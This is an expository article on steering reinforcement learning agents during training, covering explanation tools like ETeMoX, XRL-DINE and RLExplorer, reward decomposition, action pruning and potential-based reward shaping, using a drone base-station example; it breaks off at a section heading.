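# Steering Reinforcement Learning During Training with Runtime Explanations and Controls

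## What is steering a learning agent during training?

Steering a learning agent means changing its training partway through, based on the results so far. A developer might lower the learning rate, make the agent explore more, or return it to an earlier saved copy. Developers more commonly let the training finish, study the records, and train the agent again if it has learned the wrong thing. With steering, a developer who can see early on why the agent behaves as it does might correct it and avoid the second run. This requires explanations during training and controls for acting on them.

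### How a reinforcement learning agent learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. It then receives a number, the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, treats the policy and the value of a state as two of the field's central elements. A training run is one continuous process that begins with the agent in its starting state and updates the policy through experience until the run ends.

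Most of what follows uses one example, taken from *Event-driven temporal models for explanations* (Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues, 2021), in which simulated drones carry mobile phone base stations. When a crowd overloads the local network or a mast fails, the drones fly in and learn where to hover to connect as many phones as possible. A drone's state is roughly its position, and at each step it can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. Its reward depends on how many phones it connects. One training run had two drones, 1,050 phone users and ten episodes of 2,000 steps each. Other groups study the same problem. *Energy-aware optimization of UAV base stations placement via decentralized multi-agent Q-learning* (Omoniwa, Galkin and Dusparic, 2021) gave every drone its own learning agent, which also had to save energy.

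A drone may have to cross empty ground to reach a crowd, so it has to weigh later rewards against immediate ones. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the discount factor, γ, as the importance of future rewards relative to immediate ones. It lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps after the next one counts about 35% as much.

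The agent also has to divide its time between exploitation (taking the action that currently looks best) and exploration (trying something else in case it turns out better). A common method is to take a random action with some small probability and the best-looking action otherwise. If that probability is too low, the drone may never find the crowd, and if it is too high, the drone keeps wandering away from a good position.

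Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking that action in that state. After each step, in which the agent receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the algorithm corrects the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the new state. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. A closely related algorithm is SARSA, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. Its update differs in one term:

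SARSA: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. Suppose a drone's entry for "east" is 100, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and flying east brings a reward of 20. In the new position, the best action is "stay", with a value of 120, but the drone explores and flies north instead, which has a value of 40. Q-learning uses the 120 and raises the entry for "east" to 114, while SARSA uses the 40 and lowers it to 78.

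Q-learning is therefore an "off-policy" method. It learns the value of the best policy whatever the agent does during training, as long as the agent explores enough. SARSA is "on-policy" and learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including its exploratory moves. The textbook section *On-Policy Learning*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, points out that an on-policy learner can thus account for the penalties of exploring, which matters where a wrong move is dangerous. The distinction also matters for steering, because a developer who raises the exploration rate halfway through a SARSA run changes the quantity the table estimates, whereas in Q-learning the same change affects only which experiences update the table.

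### Three ways to correct a run

Suppose a hypothetical drone explores too little. In the first episode it finds a car park with eighty phones, settles above it and never discovers the stadium at the other end of the map. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues found that their own Q-learning drones explored in only 1.41% of steps, and they suggested more exploration as a possible improvement.

With offline diagnosis, the developer lets the run finish, which takes 20,000 steps per drone. The developer then sees from the records that the drone hardly moved after the first episode, raises the exploration rate, and trains again from the beginning, which brings the total to 40,000 steps.

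A developer who watches the run can do better by restarting early. They see the reward level off, stop the run at the end of the third episode, correct the setting and start again. This is called stop-and-restart, and it takes 6,000 steps before the restart and 20,000 after it.

With steering, the developer raises the exploration rate at the same moment and lets the run continue. If the change works, the total stays at 20,000 steps.

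That calculation overstates the case for steering because it assumes the drone can overwrite what it has already learned. A restarted drone begins with an empty table and the right setting. The steered drone keeps a table with high values for the car park, and the remaining 14,000 steps may or may not be enough to correct them. Whether the old experience helps or hinders will depend on the fault.

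Zhang, Lu and Deng (2025), in *Interactive Training*, compare conventional training to baking in a closed oven and live intervention to cooking on a stove, where the cook adjusts the heat in response to what is in the pan. Their case studies are not in reinforcement learning, but the complaint about restarts also applies there, because every job resubmitted to a shared computing cluster goes back into the queue. They also note that conventional training sometimes involves manual intervention. When Meta trained its OPT language model, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and engineers chose checkpoints (saved copies of the model) by hand to recover when the loss diverged. Returning to a checkpoint, called a rollback, falls between restarting and steering because it discards part of the run and keeps the rest.

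Both stop-and-restart and steering depend on what the developer can see. Most training software reports telemetry, which is measurements of the run such as reward and loss. In the drone example, the reward curve goes flat, which could have several causes. The drone may have found the best position, in which case the developer should leave it alone. It may be exploring too little. Or the other drone may be taking over its phones, which calls for a different reward rather than more exploration. A runtime explanation, meaning an account of the agent's decisions or learning that is available during the run, would help the developer distinguish these cases. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues point out that a bad choice of action can derail learning, yet developers see only the overall reward, some time later, and can hardly trace it back to the situation where things went wrong.

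### Where the proposal comes from

The idea began outside reinforcement learning, in research on self-adaptive systems, which are programs that reconfigure themselves while running. *Towards History-Aware Self-Adaptation with Explanation Capabilities* (Garcia Dominguez, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) proposed four levels of capability for these systems. *Temporal Models for History-Aware Explainability* (Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues, 2020) described the levels in detail. Each level requires the ones below it.

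Level 1 is explanation after the fact. The system writes a log as it runs, and once it has finished or crashed, people search the log for the reasons behind its behaviour. At level 2, they can ask about those reasons while the system is still running.

The 2020 paper illustrates why access to the system's history is useful. Its test system copied data between servers and repeatedly chose between two network layouts, one that saved energy and one that was more reliable. At step 719 it chose the energy-saving layout although its estimate for meeting the reliability goal was only 0.85. The estimate fell to 0.84 at the next step, then rose to 0.94 by step 722. A query over the history found 29 such sequences in 2,000 steps. An operator who could override the system but couldn't see that history might well have done so during the dip.

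Level 3 adds "effectors", or actuators, through which an outside person or program can change what the system does. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues set two conditions. The controls should let people express changing preferences without overwhelming them with low-level detail, and the system should record every intervention because it has handed over part of its control. At level 4, the system uses its own history to make decisions. It might detect a slow decline that no single step reveals, or look up how similar choices turned out before.

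In 2020 only the two lower levels existed. The 2021 paper applied the scheme to reinforcement learning and built runtime explanations for developers with ETeMoX, a tool that stores selected moments of a run and answers queries about them. The paper left the actuators to future work, but said that explanations together with actuators would let a developer "steer the learning process and modify it when required". It identified this with level 3, and a working version came later.

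The proposal is thin because the paper neither lists controls nor designs any, and only its remark about exploration comes close to naming a setting that a developer might change. The roadmap is also harder to apply to training than its numbered levels suggest. An intervention in the data-copying system changes a decision, while one in a training run changes how the agent will learn to decide, and the effect may show only after thousands of further steps. The drone system's own developers had validated the explanations, but Parra-Ullauri and colleagues wrote that further studies were needed to establish whether explanations help developers in general to improve their systems.

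Controls are still scarcer than tools for monitoring training. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Interactive Training 2* that experiment trackers show how training is going, but changing a live run still usually requires code written for a specific training program.

### Developer, trainer and end user

The literature on "human-in-the-loop" learning covers most of the ways people take part in reinforcement learning. Steering, as used here, is the developer's job of deciding how training proceeds, including which algorithm, settings and reward function to use and when to stop. A trainer teaches the agent within the setup the developer has chosen. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, makes much the same distinction between the decisions people have to make about the learning process and the help they can give to speed it up.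 To help, a pilot can demonstrate how to fly, for instance, and a layperson can mark behaviour as good or bad.

A trainer's advice can enter learning at different points. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) distinguishes reward shaping, which turns advice into extra reward, from value shaping, which turns it into preferences between actions. Decision biasing applies the advice directly to the agent's choice of action, and policy shaping builds it into the policy. In robotics, the trainer may take the controls when the robot gets into a dangerous or unproductive state. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, call the result a "human bottleneck" because fatigue and cost limit how long a person can keep watch. A developer who steers training also has to watch it, though presumably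 less closely.

In the drone example, a trainer might reward the drone for each move towards the stadium. The developer might raise the exploration rate, or rewrite the reward function so that a drone gains nothing by taking phones from its neighbour. The end user is the person on the ground who wants a signal and has no say in the training. All three may want explanations, but for different purposes, so the survey *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* considers lay people, domain experts and machine learning specialists as separate audiences. In a small project, one person may be both developer and trainer. That person is training when they give the agent a reward, and steering when they change the reward function during the run.

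### The open question

A fair test of whether steering leads to better agents than offline diagnosis would compare a developer who steers with one who reads the records and trains again, giving both the same number of training steps. In the drone example, the developer who steers would also have 40,000 steps, and might use the second half on another run. It is easy to show that a steered run beats one that nobody touched, but that comparison leaves out offline diagnosis.

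Current tools do not settle the matter. Zhang, Pan and colleagues demonstrated their system on five tasks, including a reinforcement learning task called Countdown. Accuracy on the hardest Countdown problems rose from 0.032 in the first round to 0.232 in the best one. A language model adjusted settings during the later rounds, but every round also started with a fresh model and a plan based on the failures of earlier rounds, which is a form of offline diagnosis. The figures do not show how much each contributed, and the researchers say that the scores are "not controlled comparisons".

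An experiment in *ModHarness-RL* (2026) comes closer to the right design, though it addresses a smaller question. Partway through a training run, an automated judge looked at how often one kind of failure had occurred and decided whether to add guidance against it. The researchers then continued the training twice from that point, once with the guidance and once without. The failure became rarer in both runs, so a developer with only the steered run could not have told how much of the improvement was due to the steering.

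## What can be explained while an agent is still training?

Research on explaining reinforcement learning mostly concerns agents that have finished learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain: the agent's whole policy, a stretch of its behaviour, or a single choice of action. It has no category for the learning process. A developer could apply some of these methods to a checkpoint partway through a run, but that would only show the policy at that moment. To see how the policy got there, the developer needs a record kept throughout the run.

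### Asking questions about a run's history

ETeMoX, the tool that Parra-Ullauri and colleagues applied to the drones, keeps such a record. The only addition to the training program is code that sends a message at every step with the drone's state, action and reward, and the current Q-values. ETeMoX runs separately (in the test, on a different computer) and processes these messages in four stages.

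A translator first converts each message into the format the rest of the tool uses. The researchers wrote the translator by hand, and each new training program needs its own.

Next, a filter passes on only the messages that match patterns the developer wrote beforehand. A pattern can be as simple as "every tenth step", or it can describe a situation, such as a drone taking an action that does not have the highest Q-value.

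The messages that get through go into a temporal graph database. A graph database stores items and the links between them, and a temporal one also keeps earlier versions. Here, each decision links to what the drone observed at the time, the actions available and their estimated values. To save space, the database writes only what has changed.

Finally, the developer writes queries, which the explainer runs over the stored history. Each query returns a plot, a table, a list of matching moments, or a yes-or-no answer. A query can relate several quantities over time, such as a phone's signal from each of two drones at one step and three steps later.

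ETeMoX works only with logged data, so it does not depend on how the agent learns. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues tested it with Q-learning, SARSA and DQN (deep Q-network), which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network that estimates them. Each algorithm trained the two drones in the set-up described earlier, which produced 40,000 decisions to record.

| | Q-learning | SARSA | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
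| Storage, full history | 126 MB | 129 MB | 162 MB |
| Storage, every tenth step | 15 MB | 16 MB | 24 MB |
| Reward query, full history | 42.9 s | 43.2 s | 42.0 s |
| Reward query, every tenth step | 4.7 s | 4.8 s | 4.6 s |
| Steps counted as exploration | 1.41% | 7.99% | 7.82% |
| Handovers between drones | 1,784 | 590 | 82,176 |
| Handover query | 917 s | 1,132 s | 7,914 s |

The reward query calculated how many phones the drones connected on average in each episode. Keeping only every tenth step cut both storage and waiting time by 85% or more, and the resulting averages did not differ significantly from those of the full history. Keeping every hundredth step took less than 2 MB and also produced no significant difference, but keeping every 500th step produced a significant one. With only ten episodes to compare, the statistical test could miss a moderate difference. However, the record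 of every tenth step showed the same best episode for each algorithm as the full history.

Thinning the record this way preserves averages but loses most rare events. ETeMoX counted 562 exploratory steps in the Q-learning run, and a record of every tenth step would contain about 56 of them. A developer who wants all 562 can write a filter for exploration. The researchers also tried this, and the resulting database took up 8.8 MB but showed the average reward less precisely. So the developer has to decide in advance what to keep, and may not yet know what will go wrong.

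### Problems with the answers

ETeMoX does not record exploration directly, so the query infers it by checking whether the drone took an action whose Q-value was below the highest available. A random move that happens to have the highest Q-value therefore counts as exploitation. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues acknowledge that the same can happen when several actions tie for the highest value.

The query also skips every state whose highest value is zero. If the Q-table starts out full of zeros, as is common, this excludes all the positions where the drone has not yet learned anything, and any move from there is exploration in the ordinary sense. A neural network's estimates will hardly ever be exactly zero, so the rule also treats DQN differently from the other two algorithms. Q-learning's true exploration rate is probably higher than 1.41%, though it's hard to say by how much. The training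 program could measure it directly by logging a flag whenever it draws a random action.

The handover query looks for a phone that has a good signal from one drone and then, three steps later, a stronger signal from the other. Drones that cooperate well should keep such switches rare. DQN's drones averaged about four switches per step, while Q-learning's averaged one every 11 steps and SARSA's one every 34.

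As printed, however, the query does not check that the first drone initially had the stronger signal. A phone within range of both drones, but always better served by the second, would seem to match repeatedly. Some of DQN's 82,176 handovers may therefore come from phones that never switched. The fault would then be overlapping coverage, which a developer might correct differently.

Parra-Ullauri and colleagues also misreport the results in two places. They give Q-learning's handovers as 4.2 × 10⁻⁵% of the 42 million cases the query had to check, but that number is the fraction. The percentage is about 0.004%, and about 0.2% for DQN. More importantly, they partly attribute Q-learning's success in connecting phones to its having fewer handovers than SARSA and DQN, but by their own count it had three times as many as SARSA.

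The DQN query took 2 hours and 12 minutes, by which time a short run may be over.

### Splitting a decision into its reasons

A history can show that a drone flew east, and even that "east" had the highest Q-value, without showing why the value was high. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, address this by splitting up the reward. Many reward functions are sums of several components, although the agent normally receives only the total. If the agent receives each component c separately, it can learn a separate Q-value for each, and these add up to the overall one:

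Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over all components c

Suppose a drone earns a reward for the phones it connects and pays a penalty for the energy it uses. In one position, it has these estimates:

| Action | Phones | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 90 | −30 | 60 |
| Stay | 50 | −5 | 45 |

The drone flies east because that is worth 60 and staying is worth 45. Subtracting one row from the other shows that east is worth 40 more for the phones and 25 less for energy. A developer who thinks the drone is wasting its battery can see that the phones outweigh the extra energy use. They can also see roughly what would change the decision. If the energy penalty counted double, east would be worth 30 and staying 40, so the drone would stay.

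Two components are easy to read, but some reward functions have more than ten. For these, Juozapaitis and colleagues calculate a "minimal sufficient explanation", which includes the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Say the drone's reward also covered signal quality, which favoured east by 6, and interference, which favoured staying by 3. The disadvantages of flying east would total 28. The phones' advantage of 40 is enough to outweigh them, so the explanation can leave out signal quality.

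The component values are only useful if the agent learns them all using the same next action. Suppose flying east takes the drone to a position where it can either stay, worth 100 for phones and −20 for energy, or land, worth 0 for both. The drone will stay, since the total of 80 is higher. The algorithm that Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend therefore uses the values for staying when it updates both components. An earlier method called HRA uses each component's own best action, so it updates the phones component with the value for staying, 100, and the energy component with the value for landing, 0. These add up to 100, which is more than the total for either action.

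Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent with HRA in a small grid world with cliffs, monsters, gold and treasure. The agent reached the cell directly below the treasure, then kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. The component values showed that it avoided the treasure, which would have ended the episode, because it overestimated how much gold it could still collect. The total Q-values would not have shown that the error was in the gold component.

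A further difficulty is that the component values may be wrong while an agent is still training. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that their recommended algorithm eventually learns the correct values when they are stored in a table, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. The proof doesn't cover the values halfway through a run. In the grid world, which was small enough to calculate the true values, the neural-network version of the algorithm had almost no error, but only after training. Until then, a developer should read the components as fallible estimates of what will happen. They still explain the agent's choice when it isn't exploring, because the agent chooses by adding them up.

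Decomposition also changes the agent, which can affect how well it learns. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extended decomposition to actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy separately from the Q-values. On eight simulated control tasks, the simplest version did significantly worse than the ordinary algorithm, and it took two modifications to bring performance back up. A developer who wants this kind of explanation has to plan for it before training begins.

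### Choosing which decisions to show

Nobody can read 40,000 decisions, even if a tool breaks down each one well. *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Feit, Metzger and Pohl, 2022) combines reward decomposition with a method for finding noteworthy moments. Its tool, XRL-DINE, shows the run as a timeline and marks certain decisions.

One type of mark, the "important interaction", shows where the agent chose a different action from the one with the highest value for one of its reward components. In the example above, the drone flew east although staying had the highest energy value. XRL-DINE marks such a decision if that component's values differ between actions by more than a threshold set by the developer. When the values are nearly equal, the choice of action makes little difference to that component's expected reward.

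A second type, the "reward channel extremum", marks peaks and troughs. A state is a peak if its value exceeds that of every state that could come next, again by a margin the developer sets. The agent has no model of what comes next, so XRL-DINE trains an extra neural network on the agent's past experience to predict it. Early in a run, that network has little experience to learn from, so its predictions may be poor.

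The tool also charts how much each component contributes to each action. To make the components comparable, it subtracts each one's lowest value from all of its values. For the drone, the phones then contribute 40 to flying east and 0 to staying, while energy contributes 0 to flying east and 25 to staying.

Feit and colleagues demonstrated XRL-DINE on a simulated web application. The agent could add or remove servers, and it could change how many pages included optional extras such as recommendations, which take more computing power. Its reward combined user satisfaction, revenue and running costs. When traffic rose, the agent cut back on the extras and did not add servers, although for about a dozen steps the revenue component favoured adding them. The chart for one of these decisions showed that user satisfaction was the main reason for leaving things as they were, but that it would not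 have been enough without the small contribution from running costs. A developer who disagreed with the strategy would know from this which reward weights to reconsider.

This information is useful for steering, but Feit and colleagues deliberately took their example from after the agent's learning had first converged, at around step 22,575. They did not show whether the marks make sense while the policy is still changing quickly. Which decisions are marked as important also depends heavily on the settings. In a recording of 62,000 steps, adjusting the first threshold changed the share of marked decisions from almost none to almost all.

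XRL-DINE would also fail to show that one drone was taking over the other's phones, because it explains one agent at a time and does not take other agents' decisions into account. It also needs Q-values, and some reinforcement learning algorithms learn a policy without them. In *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023) later tested the tool with 54 software engineers.

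### Turning measurements into warnings

ETeMoX and XRL-DINE rely on the developer to recognise a fault. Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024) tried to automate that step in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*. Mistakes in a reinforcement learning program often produce no error message. The program runs normally, but the agent learns badly.

RLExplorer collects rewards, actions, states and network weights during the run and compares them with the values expected in healthy training. For example, the exploration rate should fall gradually, so the tool issues a warning if the rate of decline changes too sharply. It also warns if the network's output for a fixed set of states changes too much between successive updates. It flags agents that keep repeating the same action, and agents whose choices become more random early in training, when they should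 become less random. Each warning comes with an explanation and suggested remedies.

Some checks run throughout training, while others run only in the first 20% of episodes, when the agent should be exploring, or in the last 20%, when its behaviour should have settled.

Bouchoucha and colleagues tested RLExplorer on 11 faulty programs posted on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The programs contained 12 known faults, and RLExplorer correctly diagnosed 10. It missed a wrongly calculated discounted reward and a missing part of a neural network, though in the first case it warned that learning was going badly. The checks slowed training by 16.2% on average. In a user study, 15 practitioners found more faults with the tool than without it.

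Ten out of 12 is encouraging, but most of the programs trained the same algorithm, DQN, on the same simple task of balancing a pole on a cart. All of them were faulty, so the test could not measure how often RLExplorer raises an alarm about a sound program. RLExplorer also gave warnings that the Stack Overflow posts did not mention. Bouchoucha and colleagues judged these to be related to the main fault, but say they could not analyse false alarms comprehensively.

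RLExplorer seems likely to raise false alarms in the drone example, where one drone settled above the car park and never found the stadium. It would warn of "action stagnation" once that drone had stayed put more than ten times, which is early enough to be useful. But a drone that had found the stadium would also stay put and trigger the same warning. Another check, for agents trapped at a low reward, might distinguish the two cases. However, it requires the maximum reward, which the developer may not know, and it runs only in the last 20% of episodes. In a run of ten episodes, those are the ninth and tenth, which leaves little training to steer.

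### From description to cause

Bouchoucha and colleagues caution that their tool may link a warning to the wrong cause, since a single symptom can have several. For instance, strong fluctuations in how random the agent's choices are indicate unstable learning, which may be due to a high learning rate or to something else. Feit and colleagues likewise describe XRL-DINE as "not yet causal". This is a serious limitation for a developer who wants to intervene, because choosing a remedy requires knowing what would happen if something were changed, and an accurate description of the run is not enough for that.

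MacGlashan and colleagues partly address this with a measure they call influence, which is how much the agent's action would change if one component of the reward were missing. Without the energy penalty, the drone in the example would compare 90 with 50 and still fly east. Without the reward for phones, it would compare −30 with −5 and stay. So only the reward for phones affects the drone's choice. A component's size can be misleading, because one that adds 1,000 to every action has no influence.

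Strictly, the measure should compare the best policy for the full reward with the best policy for the reward without one component, but that would mean training another agent for every component. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore approximate it from the Q-values the agent already has, by comparing the direction in which a single update would move the policy with and without the component. This identifies what the current decision depends on, given what the agent has learned so far, but doesn't predict what the agent would learn if the developer removed the component for the rest of the run.

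They did, however, use decomposition to find reward components that were holding back exploration, and then introduced those components gradually during policy training, so the diagnosis at least suggested a specific change.

The ETeMoX experiment stopped short of that. Its exploration figure for Q-learning describes how much the agent explored, but the suggestion that more exploration would help is a causal claim, which Parra-Ullauri and colleagues never tested. Their results offer it little support. Q-learning explored least and was already connecting the most phones, while SARSA and DQN explored about equally and DQN did worse than SARSA. The three algorithms differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't refute the suggestion either.

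A direct test would use the paired design of the ModHarness-RL experiment, continuing a Q-learning run from one checkpoint with and without a higher exploration rate. One such pair would not be enough. Bouchoucha and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning results are noisy and that most experiments need several runs with different random seeds to support a conclusion.

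## Which parts of training can be changed mid-run, and with what effect?

A developer who spots a fault in a live run can change the learning algorithm, the objective (the reward the agent tries to collect), the experience the agent learns from, or the run as a whole. The table groups the common actuators into these four categories. Each actuator suits certain symptoms and leaves other parts of the training unchanged, so it may not fix a fault in those parts.

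| Group | Actuator | Symptom it suits | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Learning rate | Estimates swing widely or barely move | The goal and the estimates so far |
| Algorithm | Exploration rate | Reward levels off early and the agent repeats itself | The goal and the estimates so far |
| Algorithm | Clipping | The policy lurches from one update to the next | The goal and the incoming experience |
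| Objective | Reward weight | The agent learns well but strikes the wrong balance | The environment and the learning method |
| Objective | Added reward | The agent rarely comes across a reward | The best policy, if the addition has the right form |
| Experience | Task difficulty | The agent nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds | The reward function and the algorithm |
| Experience | Allowed actions | The agent wastes steps or does damage with actions known to be bad | The algorithm and the remaining actions |
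| Experience | Takeover by a person | The agent is stuck or in danger | The policy, unless the agent learns from the takeover |
| Run | Pause | The developer needs time to investigate | Everything the agent has learned |
| Run | Rollback | Performance suddenly collapses | The cause of the collapse |
| Run | Stop | The run is unsafe or not worth continuing | The faulty setup, which the next run would inherit |

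A few training settings also change the agent's objective. One is the discount factor γ, which usually sits in the same configuration file as the learning rate. A steady reward of 1 per step is worth 10 in total when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, so raising γ mid-run may change which policy is best. Another is the entropy bonus, a small extra reward for acting unpredictably that many algorithms that learn a policy directly use to encourage exploration. As long as the bonus lasts, the agent gives up some of the task's reward to get it.

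### Changing how the agent learns

If a drone's phone count fluctuates because people are walking about, a learning rate of 0.5 makes its Q-values jump with every fluctuation. Lowering the rate to 0.1 steadies them but also makes them slower to reflect real changes.

Clipping serves a related purpose in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that updates the policy directly. PPO compares an action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the old one. Once that ratio leaves a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2, the agent gains nothing by moving it further. For example, an action chosen half the time under the old policy can rise to about 60% before the incentive ends. A narrower range suits a policy that changes too abruptly, which is one of the faults RLExplorer checks for. However, if the reward favours the wrong behaviour, the agent will still learn that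 behaviour in smaller steps.

With 14,000 steps left, the drone stuck above the car park has a realistic chance of escaping at an exploration rate of 50%, but not at 10%. Suppose it has learned to fly back to the car park from anywhere within two cells of it. To escape eastwards, it needs three random moves east in a row. With five actions to choose from and an exploration rate of 10%, each such move has a 2% chance, so three in a row happen about once in 125,000 attempts. At 50%, they happen about once in 1,000. Roundabout routes improve these odds somewhat. However, at the higher rate, half of the drone's actions would be random. It might be more efficient to start the next episode with the drone near the stadium, which changes its experience but not the algorithm.

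### A program between the agent and its environment

People can change an agent's experience or reward without access to its learning algorithm. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) sets out a general scheme for doing this, in which everything that passes between the agent and the environment goes through a "protocol program". Like the agent, the program takes in a state and a reward and returns an action, so it can stand in for the agent and consult both the agent and a human adviser as needed. The adviser does not have to know how the agent learns.

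The program can alter the states the agent sees, the actions that reach the environment, and the rewards that come back. Altering these singly or in combination gives seven families of intervention. The program can let the person take over by replacing the agent's actions with the person's, though this can distort the values the agent learns. It can also connect the agent to a simulator until the person judges the agent ready for the real environment, or hide features of the state that would confuse the agent.

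The scheme therefore lets a developer change the objective and the experience, but not the learning rate or the clipping range, which are inside the agent. It also can't roll the agent back, because it has no access to the agent's memory. This separation lets the developer keep the same program when they switch to another algorithm.

Abel and colleagues work out in detail one intervention, called action pruning. In their example grid, the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −200 for entering a lava pit. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the program withholds the action from the environment. It returns the agent's current cell as the next state, with a reward of −200 or less. The agent receives no sign that anyone intervened, but it becomes less likely to try the move again. The program also stores the blocked move, so the person only has to catch each mistake once.

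Blocking actions that are merely poor is riskier, because the developer might block the best one by mistake. Abel and colleagues offer a rule for a developer whose Q-value estimates are all within β of the true values. The program blocks an action only if its estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate in that state. This rule never blocks the best action, because that action's estimate is at most β too low and any other action's is at most β too high.

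Suppose the developer estimates that flying east is worth 60 and staying is worth 45, each to within 5. The cut-off is 50, so the program blocks staying. If the estimates are accurate only to within 10, the cut-off drops to 40 and the program allows staying. This is correct because the true values could be 50 for east and 55 for staying.

An action that passes this test can be up to 4β worse than the best one. If the agent makes such a mistake at every step, the losses add up and can reach 4β/(1 − γ), which is 40β when γ is 0.9. Abel and colleagues also state that the value of the agent's policy is never more than 4β below the optimum, but their proof covers only a single choice.

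Two small experiments tested pruning. The first used Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong, with a large penalty for moving the paddle above a speed limit. The program blocked every action that would have broken the limit. Across 400,000 actions, the total returns of an agent trained without pruning were about five times worse. By the end, however, that agent had learned to avoid high speeds and performed almost as well, so the main benefit of pruning was fewer penalties during training.

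In the second experiment, a taxi had to deliver a passenger on a 10 × 10 grid, and the program blocked any attempt to drop the passenger off in the wrong place. Q-learning collected substantially more reward with the block than without it. R-MAX, an algorithm that builds a model of its environment, solved the task within a few episodes.

The researchers wrote both rules before training began, and no person took part in either run. A developer who has to choose a block halfway through, and is less sure what is going wrong, could well do worse.

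Catastrophic actions are also harder to prevent in larger environments, because a list of stored mistakes will never cover every situation. Abel and colleagues suggest training a classifier on the person's decisions and letting it take over from the person. It would have to recognise every catastrophic action, even in the new situations the agent keeps reaching as it learns. Some dangers also need an early response, such as a fast car heading for a crash, where the person would have to step in well beforehand because the car can't brake at the last second as a slow one can.

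### Changing the reward without changing the goal

Suppose the developer wants to lure the drone to the stadium and adds a bonus of 5 for every move towards it. The drone can now collect that bonus over and over by flying back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell found a way round this in 1999, called potential-based shaping, which Abel and colleagues include in their scheme. The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which in this case would be higher nearer the stadium. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its usual reward plus

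F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ at 0.9, moving from a cell with potential 40 to one with potential 50 gives a reward of 45 − 40 = 5, and moving back gives 36 − 50 = −14. After discounting the second move, the round trip totals 5 − 0.9 × 14 = −7.6. Hovering in the first cell for two steps gives −4 per step, which also totals −7.6 after discounting, so the drone gains nothing by flying back and forth.

This works because the terms cancel. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions sum to

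[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Over an episode, every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The last term shrinks to almost nothing in a long episode, and in a short one the developer can set the potential of the final state to zero. All the actions available in s₀ therefore lose the same amount, Φ(s₀), which leaves their ranking and the optimal policies unchanged.

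Potential-based shaping can still change how quickly the agent finds an optimal policy. Abel and colleagues cite a proof by Wiewiora and colleagues that, for Q-learning and under certain assumptions, this shaping is equivalent to starting the Q-table with different values. A good potential guides the agent toward better actions early in learning, while a bad one temporarily misdirects it.

A developer who is steering will want to introduce or adjust the potential partway through a run. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the optimal policies stay the same even then, provided the addition takes the form

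F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent was in s and t′ the time at which it reaches s′. The potential that the program adds when the agent arrives in a state must be the one it subtracts when the agent leaves. If the developer edits Φ in between, the program has to use the old number once more.

The guarantee covers only which policies are optimal, so the agent may still make worse choices while it adjusts. Suppose the developer raises the potential of only the drone's current position by 20. All the Q-values for that position should then fall by 20, but Q-learning corrects only the Q-value for the action the drone takes. The Q-value for moving east drops from 60 towards 40, while the Q-value for staying remains at 45. With a learning rate of 0.1, staying has the higher Q-value after 14 updates, and the drone then mostly stays until that value has fallen too.

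Changing a reward weight, by contrast, can change which policy is optimal. In the earlier example, doubling the energy penalty made staying worth more than flying east. Changing a weight is appropriate when the agent has learned its task well but the developer wants different behavior. If the agent is just learning slowly, a new weight may teach it a different task instead. The change also makes the reward curve misleading, because rewards before and after it measure different things, so the developer should keep tracking phones and energy separately.

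Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observes that most research reports results on established benchmarks with ready-made reward functions, whereas in real applications the choice of reward can determine whether a project succeeds. He also investigates constraints as a more direct way to specify behaviour. For the drone, a developer might set a limit on energy use instead of guessing which weight would produce it.

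### How long a change takes to show

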